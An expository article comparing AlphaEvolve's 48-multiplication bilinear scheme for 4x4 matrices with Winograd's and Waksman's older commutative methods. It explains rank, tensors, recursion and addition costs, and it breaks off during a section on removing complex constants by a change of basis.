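# The Winograd and Waksman precedents for AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication 4×4 matrix result

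## What DeepMind claimed and how multiplications are counted

On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaEvolve* that its system of the same name, in which language models write and revise computer programs, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The following week, a contributor to MaplePrimes, a site for users of the algebra software Maple, objected in *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* that Winograd had already reached 48 in 1968 and Waksman had reached 46 in 1970.

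All of these numbers are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Winograd's and Waksman's methods work only if the matrix entries give the same result when multiplied in either order. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't require this, so it also works on matrices whose entries are themselves matrices. This matters because of which multiplications specialists count.

### The schoolbook count

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, one takes each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the entries in pairs and adds up the results. For 4×4 matrices, the entry in row i and column j of the product C = AB is

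$$c_{ij} = a_{i1}b_{1j} + a_{i2}b_{2j} + a_{i3}b_{3j} + a_{i4}b_{4j}$$

which takes four multiplications and three additions. C has 16 entries, so the whole job takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions. For n×n matrices the counts are n³ and n²(n−1), as Bläser (2013), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, sets out at the start of a survey of the field.

The convention is to count only the 64 *scalar multiplications*, each of which multiplies two computed quantities. The count excludes additions, subtractions and multiplications by a fixed constant such as 2 or ½.

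Counting only multiplications makes sense when the matrix entries are themselves large matrices. Adding two 1000×1000 matrices takes a million additions. Multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications and nearly a billion additions, about two thousand times as much work, so a method that avoids one such product can use many extra matrix additions and still save work. The remark by Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* that "multiplications matter much more than additions for overall efficiency" holds in this case. Trading multiplications for additions gains little when the entries are single numbers because, as Bläser concedes, a modern chip takes about as many cycles to add two numbers as to multiply them.

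### Strassen's seven products

For 2×2 matrices the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications. Harry Lewis, who edited a 2021 reprint of Strassen's paper, suggests that Strassen may have been trying to prove that nobody could do better when he found a way to do it with seven. Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*, computes these products:

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) &\qquad m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
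m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} &\qquad m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}\,(b_{12}-b_{22}) &\qquad m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}\,(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}
$$

and then combines them into the four entries of the answer:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_7+m_4-m_5, &\qquad c_{12} &= m_3+m_5,\\
c_{21} &= m_4+m_2, &\qquad c_{22} &= m_1+m_6+m_3-m_2.
\end{aligned}
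$$

The entry c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ is the easiest to check. It expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the schoolbook formula. The other three entries also reduce to their schoolbook formulas, with more cancelling.

The seven-multiplication method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. Winograd proved soon afterwards that no method for this size can use fewer than seven multiplications, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*.

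Nothing in these formulas requires a₁₁ to be a number. Cut a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{11}&A_{12}\\A_{21}&A_{22}\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A_{11}=\begin{pmatrix}a_{11}&a_{12}\\a_{21}&a_{22}\end{pmatrix},\ \text{and so on,}
$$

do the same to B, and put the blocks into Strassen's formulas in place of the numbers. There are now seven block products to compute. The third, for example, is M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂), a product of two 2×2 matrices of numbers, so Strassen's formulas apply to it again and compute it with seven scalar multiplications. One of those seven is a₁₁(b₁₄ − b₃₄ − b₂₄ + b₄₄). Seven block products with seven scalar multiplications in each make 7 × 7 = 49, and this is the 49 that AlphaEvolve's 48 improved on.

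For 4×4 matrices of plain numbers, saving multiplications this way increases the total number of operations. Each of the seven block products takes 18 additions, and the outer level takes another 18 additions of blocks with four entries each, for 198 additions in all. With the 49 multiplications, the total is 247 operations, compared with 112 for the schoolbook method. Newer schemes have not changed this. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) deliberately reduces the number of additions, but its scheme still takes 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, or 252 in total.

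The gain comes from *recursive use*, which means cutting a large matrix into blocks, treating the blocks as entries, and applying the same scheme again inside each block product. Strassen's paper shows that matrices with 2ᵏ rows and columns take 7ᵏ multiplications this way, where the schoolbook method takes 8ᵏ. For 1024×1024 matrices that is about 282 million against 1,074 million. If the recursion continues down to single numbers, this is also roughly the size at which the method starts to need fewer operations in total. Bläser's formula for the additions gives a total of 1.97 billion operations at size 1024, against 2.15 billion for the schoolbook method, while at size 512 the schoolbook method still needs slightly fewer. Strassen's own version needs fewer operations than full recursion because it stops cutting when the blocks are no more than 32 wide and multiplies those in the ordinary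 way. From size 1024 on, each doubling of the size multiplies the work by about seven, instead of eight with the schoolbook method.

### Why the order of the factors matters

With numbers, 3 × 5 and 5 × 3 are the same. With matrices the order can change the answer:

$$
X=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
XY=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
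YX=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Two quantities x and y *commute* if xy = yx. A *commutative ring* is a number system with addition and multiplication in which every two elements commute. The real numbers and the complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are real and i² = −1) are commutative rings, but the 2×2 matrices are not.

Suppose a method for multiplying matrices produces the term ba where the correct answer contains ab. This makes no difference if a and b are numbers, but if they are the blocks X and Y, the method puts a 1 in the bottom right corner instead of the top left. A scheme for use on blocks must therefore keep the entries of A to the left of the entries of B, and it cannot rely on swapping factors to cancel unwanted terms. Strassen's scheme meets this requirement. In the expansion of c₁₂ above, the entry of A comes before the entry of B in every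 term, and the two terms that cancel do so without any swapping.

Winograd's and Waksman's methods fail it because they add entries of A and entries of B together inside a single factor, and multiplying out such factors gives terms in the wrong order. Methods that are correct only if the entries commute are called *commutative schemes*. They work for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which commute. The objection to DeepMind's announcement therefore had force, because a method with 48 multiplications had existed since 1968 for the task as the announcement described it. That method even predates the benchmark. Strassen's paper mentions it on the first page, as one that trades "roughly half of the multiplications for additions and subtractions".

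### Bilinear schemes and rank

A method that can work on blocks has a particular form. Every product it counts has a combination of entries of A on the left and a combination of entries of B on the right, as in all seven of Strassen's. This is a *bilinear scheme*. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in that research group's collection of open problems, puts the general form in one line:

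$$AB=\sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\cdot R_s(B)\cdot P_s$$

Here r is the number of products. L_s(A) is a sum of entries of A, each multiplied by a fixed constant, and R_s(B) is the same for B. Only the multiplication of L_s(A) by R_s(B) counts toward r. P_s is a table of fixed constants, the same size as the answer, that gives the product's weight in each entry. Strassen's third product, m₃, has L₃(A) = a₁₁ and R₃(B) = b₁₂ − b₂₂. P₃ has 1s in its right-hand column and 0s elsewhere, because m₃ is added only to c₁₂ and c₂₂.

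Since the A-part always stays on the left, such a formula holds over any ring that contains its constants, commutative or not. *A 52-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3 x 3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) includes this in its definition and derives from it that a scheme with r products, applied recursively through ℓ levels of blocks, takes r^ℓ multiplications. Two levels of Strassen's seven-product scheme again give 49 multiplications.

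Researchers usually search for bilinear schemes using the *matrix multiplication tensor*, a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones that records which products the schoolbook method uses. Its three axes list the entries of A, B and C. A cell contains a 1 if the schoolbook formula for its entry of C includes the product of its entries of A and B. For 4×4 matrices, each axis has length 16, so the array has 4,096 cells, 64 of which contain a 1.

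Each product in a bilinear scheme corresponds to a *rank-one* tensor, an array of the same size as the matrix multiplication tensor. The constants in L_s, R_s and P_s assign a number to every position on each of its three axes, and each cell holds the product of its three numbers. The scheme is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up to the matrix multiplication tensor, so finding a scheme with few products means writing that tensor as a sum of few rank-one tensors. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, point out that the general version of this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

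The *rank* for a given matrix size is the smallest number of products in any bilinear scheme for that size, and a "rank-49 scheme" is a bilinear scheme with 49 products. Finding such a scheme shows only that the rank is at most 49. Even for 3×3 matrices, Bläser could say only that the rank is between 19 and 23.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper behind DeepMind's announcement, uses "rank" and "number of scalar multiplications" as synonyms. The two are equivalent for bilinear schemes, but Winograd's and Waksman's methods are not bilinear, so the number of scalar multiplications they use doesn't measure the rank. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, Waksman's method needs only 46 scalar multiplications, whereas the lowest rank anyone had reached by August 2026 was 48. Epoch AI still listed 47 as unsolved at that time.

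### AlphaTensor's 47

A multiplication count may also hold only for number systems with a certain *characteristic*, which is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0. No sum of 1s equals 0 in the real or complex numbers, so their characteristic is 0 by convention. Arithmetic modulo 2 has only the numbers 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so its characteristic is 2.

Schemes can be easier to find in characteristic 2 because more terms cancel. If a combination of products leaves an unwanted 2a₁₁b₁₁ in some entry, that term is zero modulo 2 but an error over the real numbers. Conversely, a scheme that uses the constant ½ is undefined modulo 2, because it requires dividing by 2, which equals 0. Strassen's scheme uses only the constants 1, −1 and 0, so it works in every characteristic.

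In October 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve built on the company's game-playing program AlphaZero. Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for schemes into a one-player game. The board starts as the matrix multiplication tensor, and each move subtracts a rank-one tensor, which corresponds to one multiplication. The aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. For 4×4 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor needed 47 moves, the first improvement on Strassen's 49. Soon afterwards Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, of Johannes Kepler University Linz, found an unrelated 47-multiplication scheme, also modulo 2, with a week of conventional computer search. Kauers told Quanta Magazine that they could have done it earlier if someone had told them there was something to find. They had not tried the 4×4 case because they did not believe that two rounds of Strassen's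 algorithm could be beaten.

Over the real numbers, AlphaTensor did not beat 49. It found more than 14,000 nonequivalent rank-49 schemes, whereas people had previously known only Strassen's scheme applied twice. That is some evidence that 48 was hard to reach, though a failed search proves nothing about the rank. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, a restriction that much of the press missed, as a theorist observed in *Alpha Tensor* (2022) on the Computational Complexity blog. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) state the restriction in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* when they list the successive records: 49 from Strassen, then 47 "but only in characteristic 2", then AlphaEvolve's 48 over the complex numbers.

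Until May 2025, the best known rank for real and complex 4×4 matrices was 49. Some people already knew that the rank differed from the smallest number of multiplications. *Matrix multiplication update*, a blog post written after AlphaTensor and before AlphaEvolve, lists 49 for the rank and 48 for a "little-known" method by Winograd that works over a commutative ring.

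## How Winograd and Waksman multiply 4×4 matrices of numbers

The older method comes from Shmuel Winograd's 1968 paper *A New Algorithm for Inner Product*, which treats matrix multiplication as one application. The schoolbook method computes each entry of C as the inner product of a row of A and a column of B. Winograd's method saves multiplications when one needs many inner products of only a few rows and columns, as in a 4×4 matrix product, which has 16 inner products of four rows and four columns.

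### Winograd's 48

Take a row (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) of A and a column (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄) of B. The first half of their inner product is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which normally takes two multiplications. Winograd gets both terms out of one:

$$(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)=a_1a_2+a_1b_1+b_2a_2+b_2b_1$$

If the entries are numbers, b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, so the two middle terms are the ones needed. The outer terms a₁a₂ and b₂b₁ have to be subtracted, and computing them takes two more multiplications. For a single inner product, this method therefore uses more multiplications than the direct one. But a₁a₂ depends only on the row of A, so it is the same for all four entries in that row of C, and b₂b₁ is the same for all four entries in a column of C. Each product therefore has to be computed only once.

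For 4×4 matrices, the corrections for row i and column j are

$$\xi_i=a_{i1}a_{i2}+a_{i3}a_{i4},\qquad \eta_j=b_{1j}b_{2j}+b_{3j}b_{4j}$$

and each entry of the answer is

$$c_{ij}=(a_{i1}+b_{2j})(a_{i2}+b_{1j})+(a_{i3}+b_{4j})(a_{i4}+b_{3j})-\xi_i-\eta_j$$

For the row (2, 3, 1, 4) and the column (5, 1, 2, 6), the two products are (2+1)(3+5) = 24 and (1+6)(4+2) = 42. The row correction is 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, and the column correction is 5·1 + 2·6 = 17. The entry is 24 + 42 − 10 − 17 = 39. The schoolbook method gives 10 + 3 + 2 + 24, which is also 39.

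The four row corrections take two multiplications each, which makes 8, and the four column corrections take another 8. Each of the 16 entries then takes two more, which makes 32. The total is 8 + 8 + 32 = 48.

For n×n matrices with n even, the same count gives n²/2 + n²/2 + n³/2, or n³/2 + n². At n = 2 that is 8, the same as the schoolbook method. At n = 4 it saves a quarter of the multiplications, and at n = 100 it takes 510,000 instead of a million. All of the saving comes from reusing the products computed within each row of the first matrix and each column of the second. Brent (1970), in *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication*, a Stanford report, points out that the method therefore gains nothing when one of the matrices is a single row or column.

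Brent's formula gives 120 additions and subtractions for the 4×4 case, compared with 48 for the schoolbook method. Winograd's method therefore saves 16 multiplications but adds 72 additions and subtractions, so it is faster only if a multiplication takes more than four and a half times as long as an addition. The method does better on larger matrices. On an IBM 360/67, Brent found it faster than the ordinary method from about size 40 for real matrices and from about size 21 for complex matrices, whose entries take more work to multiply. For very large matrices, its running time tended to 92% of the ordinary method's for real matrices and 81% for complex ones.

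Brent also warned about rounding errors. The method adds entries of A to entries of B, and if one matrix has huge entries and the other tiny ones, the computer rounds away most digits of the tiny ones. The user therefore has to scale the matrices first so that their entries have similar magnitudes. Strassen's method doesn't need this precaution, because it never adds an entry of A to an entry of B.

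### Waksman's 46

Winograd's formula uses the corrections only as a sum, ξᵢ + ηⱼ. It never needs either of them alone. Waksman (1970), in *On Winograd's Algorithm for Inner Products*, improved the method for matrices, and the saving comes from getting these sums without computing their parts. Take Winograd's product and a second one with two signs changed:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P&=(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)=a_1a_2+a_1b_1+b_2a_2+b_2b_1\\
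Q&=(a_1-b_2)(a_2-b_1)=a_1a_2-a_1b_1-b_2a_2+b_2b_1
\end{aligned}
$$

For entries that commute, half the difference and half the sum are

$$\tfrac12(P-Q)=a_1b_1+a_2b_2,\qquad \tfrac12(P+Q)=a_1a_2+b_2b_1$$

The difference P − Q gives the wanted terms, and the sum P + Q gives the correction without another multiplication. In the numerical example, P is 24 and Q is (2−1)(3−5) = −2. Half the difference is 13, which is 2·5 + 3·1, and half the sum is 11, which is 2·3 + 1·5.

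Computing both P and Q for every entry would take as many multiplications as the schoolbook method. It is enough to do it for the first row and the first column of C. Write sᵢⱼ for the correction aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ + b₂ⱼb₁ⱼ. Every other correction then follows by addition and subtraction:

$$s_{ij}=s_{i1}+s_{1j}-s_{11}$$

On the right-hand side, sᵢ₁ contains the row part for row i and the column part for column 1, while s₁ⱼ contains the row part for row 1 and the column part for column j. Subtracting s₁₁ removes the parts for row 1 and column 1. For each entry outside the first row and column, we therefore need only P, from which we subtract sᵢⱼ.

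A 4×4 matrix has seven entries in its first row or first column and nine elsewhere. The first half of the inner products thus takes 7·2 + 9·1 = 23 multiplications. The second half, with columns 3 and 4 of A and rows 3 and 4 of B, takes another 23, which makes 46. For any even n the count is

$$\frac n2\left(n^2+2n-1\right)$$

Winograd's count in the same form is (n/2)(n² + 2n), so Waksman saves one multiplication for each pair of columns of A, or two in the 4×4 case. At n = 2, Waksman's formula gives 7, the same as Strassen's method.

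Saving these two multiplications takes many more additions. Moran and Schwartz (2023), in *Multiplying 2 × 2 Sub-Blocks Using 4 Multiplications*, give a formula for the number of other operations in Waksman's method. For 4×4 matrices the number is 176, which is 56 more than Winograd's method needs.

### The division by 2, and Rosowski's way round it

P − Q is twice the wanted sum, so Waksman's method has to halve it. This works for real and complex matrices and doesn't add to the multiplication count. The method fails in arithmetic modulo 2, where −1 equals 1, because P and Q are then the same product and their difference is always 0. Bläser therefore states Waksman's result only for characteristics other than 2.

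Rosowski (2019), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, removed this restriction and kept the count of 46. For columns 1 and 2 of A and rows 1 and 2 of B, Rosowski computes the contribution to the first column of C as

$$a_{i1}(b_{11}+a_{i2})+a_{i2}(b_{21}-a_{i1})$$

The terms aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ and −aᵢ₂aᵢ₁ cancel, again because the entries commute, and leave aᵢ₁b₁₁ + aᵢ₂b₂₁. That takes two multiplications, as in the schoolbook method, but the product aᵢ₁(b₁₁ + aᵢ₂) contains the row term aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ that the other columns need. For them the contribution is

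$$(a_{i1}+b_{2j})(a_{i2}+b_{11}+b_{1j})-a_{i1}(b_{11}+a_{i2})-b_{2j}(b_{11}+b_{1j})$$

Multiplying out gives aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + b₂ⱼaᵢ₂. The middle product was already computed for the first column, and the last product depends only on the column, so all four rows share it. The first column takes 8 multiplications, the shared products for the other three columns take 3, and the 12 remaining entries take one each. The total is again 23, or 46 for both halves. Since the formulas contain no fractions, they hold in every commutative ring, including arithmetic modulo 2.

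Rosowski also lowered the commutative count for 3×3 matrices from 22 to 21, while the best known bilinear scheme uses 23 products. If a bilinear scheme used only 21, applying it recursively would give a multiplication count that grows more slowly than Strassen's. As with 4×4 matrices, the low commutative count doesn't settle whether such a bilinear scheme exists.

In June 2025, 46 was still the best known commutative count for 4×4 matrices. Wood (2025), in *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs*, searched by computer for a lower count, working modulo 2. The program moves at random from one correct scheme to another, rewriting two products at a time without changing their sum, until a product becomes zero and drops out. All three versions of the search reached 46 for 4×4 matrices and none went below it, though this doesn't prove that 45 is impossible. The most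 thorough version took 50 hours to cover the sizes up to 5×5 and matched the best known count for each.

### Where the methods fail on blocks

Suppose now that the entries are themselves matrices, so that the order of the factors matters. Winograd's product still expands to

$$a_1a_2+a_1b_1+b_2a_2+b_2b_1$$

and the correct result is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. One of the problems is easy to repair. Winograd's original equations, which the blog post *A Brief History Of Matrix Product* (2012) transcribes, compute the column correction as b₁b₂, whereas the expansion contains b₂b₁. Computing it in the other order solves this.

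The term b₂a₂ is the obstacle. The method needs a₂b₂, but b₂ is in the left factor and a₂ is in the right one. Swapping the two factors gives (a₂+b₁)(a₁+b₂), which produces a₂b₂ but also b₁a₁ instead of a₁b₁. In either case, correcting the reversed term would take an extra multiplication, which would cancel the saving.

The earlier matrices X and Y show the error: XY has its single 1 in the top left corner, and YX has it in the bottom right. Use them as blocks in

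$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&X\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\Y&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left block of AB should be 0·0 + XY = XY. Winograd's method computes (0+Y)(X+0) = YX and subtracts the corrections 0·X and Y·0, which are both zero, so it returns YX. As a 4×4 matrix of numbers, the true product has a single 1 in row 1, column 1, but the method puts it in row 2, column 2. The same method gives the right answer when applied directly to the 16 numbers in each matrix, without blocks.

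Waksman's and Rosowski's formulas fail in the same way. Half of P − Q is actually a₁b₁ + b₂a₂, and Rosowski's expression for the later columns leaves a term in which the entry of B comes first. In Rosowski's first column, aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ and aᵢ₂aᵢ₁ no longer cancel.

Transposition partly gets around this problem. Transposing a matrix turns its rows into columns and reverses the order of a product: (XY)ᵀ = YᵀXᵀ. Rosowski uses this to build schemes that mix entries of A and B in one factor and still work on blocks, if one can transpose the blocks. These schemes need more products, with Rosowski's formula giving 58 for 4×4 matrices. Even at 14×14, the best size for the formula, using it recursively is slightly less efficient than Strassen's method.

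Moran and Schwartz note that commutative schemes can still be used at the innermost level of a recursion, where the entries are numbers. The outer levels need a bilinear scheme. To multiply 8×8 matrices, for example, one can apply Strassen's scheme once to 4×4 blocks and then use Waksman's method for each of the seven block products. This takes 7 × 46 = 322 multiplications, compared with 343 when Strassen's scheme is used at every level.

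### What a commutative scheme implies about rank

Any commutative scheme can be converted into a bilinear one, at a price. Bläser's survey gives the standard result: if a commutative scheme uses r products, the rank is at most 2r. The proof takes a general product from such a scheme, in which both factors may mix entries of A and B, and multiplies it out:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(L(A)+L'(B))\,(R'(A)+R(B))={}&L(A)R'(A)+L(A)R(B)\\
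&{}+L'(B)R'(A)+L'(B)R(B)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here L(A) and R′(A) are combinations of entries of A, and L′(B) and R(B) are combinations of entries of B. The first and last terms on the right-hand side each contain entries of only one matrix. No such terms occur in the matrix product, so they must cancel across the whole scheme and can be omitted from the start. The remaining terms are L(A)R(B) and L′(B)R′(A), and the second equals R′(A)L′(B) when the entries are numbers. Each product in the commutative scheme therefore becomes two products with A on the left and B on the right. The new formulas don't require the entries to commute, so they also hold when the entries are blocks.

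The theorem gives an upper bound on the rank of 96 from Winograd's 48 products and 92 from Waksman's 46. Both bounds are useless, since the schoolbook method already gives a bound of 64 and Strassen's scheme gives 49.

For Winograd's method, the 96 can be reduced to 64, but that is still too many. Moran and Schwartz call the conversion "unfolding" and observe that it eliminates the correction products, because they involve only one of the two matrices. This removes 16 of Winograd's 48 products. The other 32 become two products each, and these are the 64 products of the schoolbook method, a₁b₁, a₂b₂ and so on.

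The theorem also limits the saving from commutativity to a factor of two, since the rank (the number of products in the best bilinear scheme) is at most twice the commutative count. In a comment under *A Brief History Of Matrix Product*, a reader concludes that commutativity "cannot help much asymptotically". The advantage of a good bilinear scheme over the schoolbook method, by contrast, keeps growing with the size of the matrices.

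The two counts can really differ within that limit. For a 2×2 matrix times a 2×3 matrix, Waksman's method needs ten multiplications, and Bläser cites a proof by Alekseyev that the rank is eleven. For 4×4 matrices, 46 and 48 are only the best counts found so far, so they don't prove that the minimum counts differ.

### Early comparisons of the two counts

In a March 1970 Stanford report, Brent calculated the cost of Winograd's method and excluded it from recursive use because it requires entries that commute, as numbers do but blocks generally don't. A 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices of numbers was already in print. Brent used a computer to search for a bilinear scheme with 48 products that would also work on blocks, "to try to improve on Strassen's 49". The program adjusted the constants of a trial scheme step by step to try to bring its total error down to zero. Each step took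 18 seconds and progress was slow, and Brent went back to smaller matrices for lack of computer time.

Before DeepMind announced AlphaTensor in October 2022, Adam Goucher, who writes the blog Complex Projective 4-Space, noted that the best known rank for 4×4 matrix multiplication was 49, while Winograd's method needed only 48 multiplications over a commutative ring. The comparison comes at the end of *A combinatorial proof of Houston's identity*, a post about determinants whose result Houston, Goucher and Johnston later published in *A New Formula for the Determinant* (2023). Goucher asks whether some formula could compute a 3×3 determinant with fewer than eight multiplications, even though the known rank rules this out for formulas that keep the rows in separate factors. Goucher cites the 4×4 case to show that such a formula is conceivable.

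Goucher repeated the remark in *Matrix multiplication update*, written after AlphaTensor, and added that Winograd's method, unlike AlphaTensor's, cannot be applied recursively. The post still lists Winograd's method among those that work over arbitrary rings, but a reader pointed out in the comments that it needs a commutative ring.

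## AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme and its use on larger matrices

AlphaEvolve's scheme came from the kind of numerical search that Brent had tried in 1970. AlphaEvolve's language models rewrote the search program, and the improved program found the scheme.

### How the search worked

A bilinear scheme with 48 products for 4×4 matrices has 2,304 constants, because each product has 16 for the entries of each of the matrices A, B and C. The search program starts with random constants, adds up the 48 rank-one tensors they define, and compares the sum with the matrix multiplication tensor. The error is the sum of the squared differences over all 4,096 cells. The program then shifts every constant slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. If the error reaches zero, the scheme is correct, but a run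 can easily get stuck before that.

Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a plain program of this type and code for scoring it. Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, proposed edits based on earlier versions of the program and their scores. AlphaEvolve ran each edited program on a set of matrix sizes, from several random starting points, and kept the promising versions for further editing. The score combined the lowest rank that a program reached with the share of starting points that reached it. A program could therefore improve its score by reaching the same rank from more starting points.

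The white paper includes an example of such a rewritten program, the result of 15 successive edits. The new version starts from smaller constants and adds random noise to both the constants and the target. It sometimes replaces constants with random values, a step labelled "hallucination" in a code comment, and it penalises very large constants. Another penalty, which grows during the run, pushes the constants towards integers and half-integers. The starting program already used complex numbers, so the models did not introduce them. DeepMind's researchers added their own ideas to the starting program for some other matrix sizes, but the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program.

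The half-integers matter for the proof because they allow an exact check. Gradient descent works with rounded decimals, so it can only bring the error close to zero, and a tiny error doesn't guarantee that a correct scheme is nearby. For some tensors, a sum of too few rank-one tensors can get arbitrarily close without ever being equal. The scoring code therefore rounded every constant to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the scheme, so a computer can calculate all 4,096 cells exactly and compare them with the matrix multiplication tensor. John May, who wrote the objection on MaplePrimes, also checked the 48-product formulas in Maple and found them correct.

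### What recursive use gains

Each of the 48 products keeps the entries of A on the left, so the scheme also works when the entries are matrix blocks. For N×N matrices, each level of recursion multiplies N by 4 and the number of scalar multiplications by 48. Since 48 is about 4^2.7925, the count grows as N^2.7925. Two levels of Strassen's scheme also multiply N by 4, but they multiply the count by 49, which gives N^2.8074.

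Winograd's and Waksman's methods need entries that commute, so they have to treat a large matrix as one table of numbers. Their counts are close to N³/2, and they grow by a factor of nearly 64 when N quadruples. For matrices of real or complex numbers, the methods take this many scalar multiplications:

| Method | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
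| Winograd | 48 | 2,304 | 135,168 |
| Waksman | 46 | 2,296 | 135,136 |
| Strassen, recursive | 49 | 2,401 | 117,649 |
| AlphaEvolve, recursive | 48 | 2,304 | 110,592 |
| AlphaEvolve on blocks, Waksman for the last 4×4 step | 46 | 2,208 | 105,984 |

At N = 16, AlphaEvolve's scheme still ties with Winograd's method, and Waksman's uses eight fewer multiplications. At N = 64, AlphaEvolve's scheme uses 18% fewer than either. Compared with Strassen's algorithm, it uses about 2% fewer for each level of recursion, which adds up to 6% at N = 64 and 10% at N = 1024, where it uses 255 million multiplications and Strassen's uses 282 million.

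The last row of the table uses Waksman's method only at the innermost level, as in the earlier 8×8 example. At N = 64, this means 48 · 48 products of 4×4 matrices, each product taking 46 multiplications.

At N = 64, even Strassen's scheme, when combined with Waksman's method in this way, takes fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's scheme alone. Three levels of Strassen leave 343 products of 8×8 matrices, and Waksman's method computes each with 316 multiplications, for a total of 108,388. AlphaEvolve's scheme alone does not overtake this combination until N = 256, where it takes 5,308,416 multiplications against 5,311,012. If both schemes use Waksman's method at the bottom of the recursion, AlphaEvolve's takes about 2% fewer multiplications at N = 64.

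### The cost in additions

The scheme saves one multiplication but uses many more additions. May counted 1,264 in AlphaEvolve's scheme, against 318 for two levels of Strassen. Both counts are for formulas written out in full, without reusing partial sums. Reusing them reduces Strassen's count to the 198 calculated earlier, and AlphaEvolve's scheme offers even more opportunities for reuse.

How much the additions matter on large matrices depends on the number s of operations other than the 48 products in each 4×4 step. If the recursion continues down to single numbers, the total number of operations is

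$$\left(1+\frac{s}{32}\right)N^{2.7925}-\frac{s}{32}N^2$$

For Strassen's scheme the total is 7N^2.8074 − 6N². The exponents are so close that, for any matrix a computer can hold, the factor in front determines which scheme needs fewer operations. A version of the 48-product scheme by the French computer scientists Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic has s = 315, giving a factor of 10.84. It would need fewer operations than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about six trillion rows.

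Later versions of the 48-product scheme lowered this factor. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of such schemes, gives 7⅜ as the lowest so far, which corresponds to s = 204 in the 2026 scheme with 252 operations in total. That scheme needs slightly more operations than Strassen's at N = 16 (15,360 against 15,271) but fewer at N = 64 (789,504 against 798,967). However, Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme takes 15 additions per step instead of 18 and has a factor of 6, so the 48-product scheme needs fewer operations than this variant only when N reaches about a million.

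Operation counts also leave out the time a computer spends moving numbers in and out of memory. May said that Maple generally doesn't use any of these schemes, because the schoolbook method with well-organised memory access is usually fastest.

### The objection about complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's scheme contains the constant i, so some of its products may multiply two complex numbers even if both matrices are real. A complex multiplication takes three real ones. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2 June 2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, therefore concluded that the scheme needs between 50 real multiplications for real matrices, if only one product is complex, and 144, if all of them are. Strassen's scheme needs 49 and has no complex constants.

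This was a serious objection for real matrices. If more than eight of the 48 products were complex, the scheme would need more real multiplications than the schoolbook method's 64. Recursion would hardly help. If the bottom level took three times as many multiplications, a gain of 2% per level would need 54 levels to make up the difference, and the matrices would then have about 10³² rows. The objection doesn't apply to complex matrices, because every method has to multiply complex numbers for those.

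The objection held for only about two weeks. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which they revised in July 2026. They changed the basis of AlphaEvolve's scheme to get one with 48 products and only rational constants, so real matrices need 48 real multiplications.

### How a change of basis removes i

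Take three invertible 4×4 matrices of constants, U, V and W, and transform A and B before multiplying them:

$$A'=UAV^{-1},\qquad B'=VBW^{-1},\qquad A'B'=U(AB)W^{-1}$$

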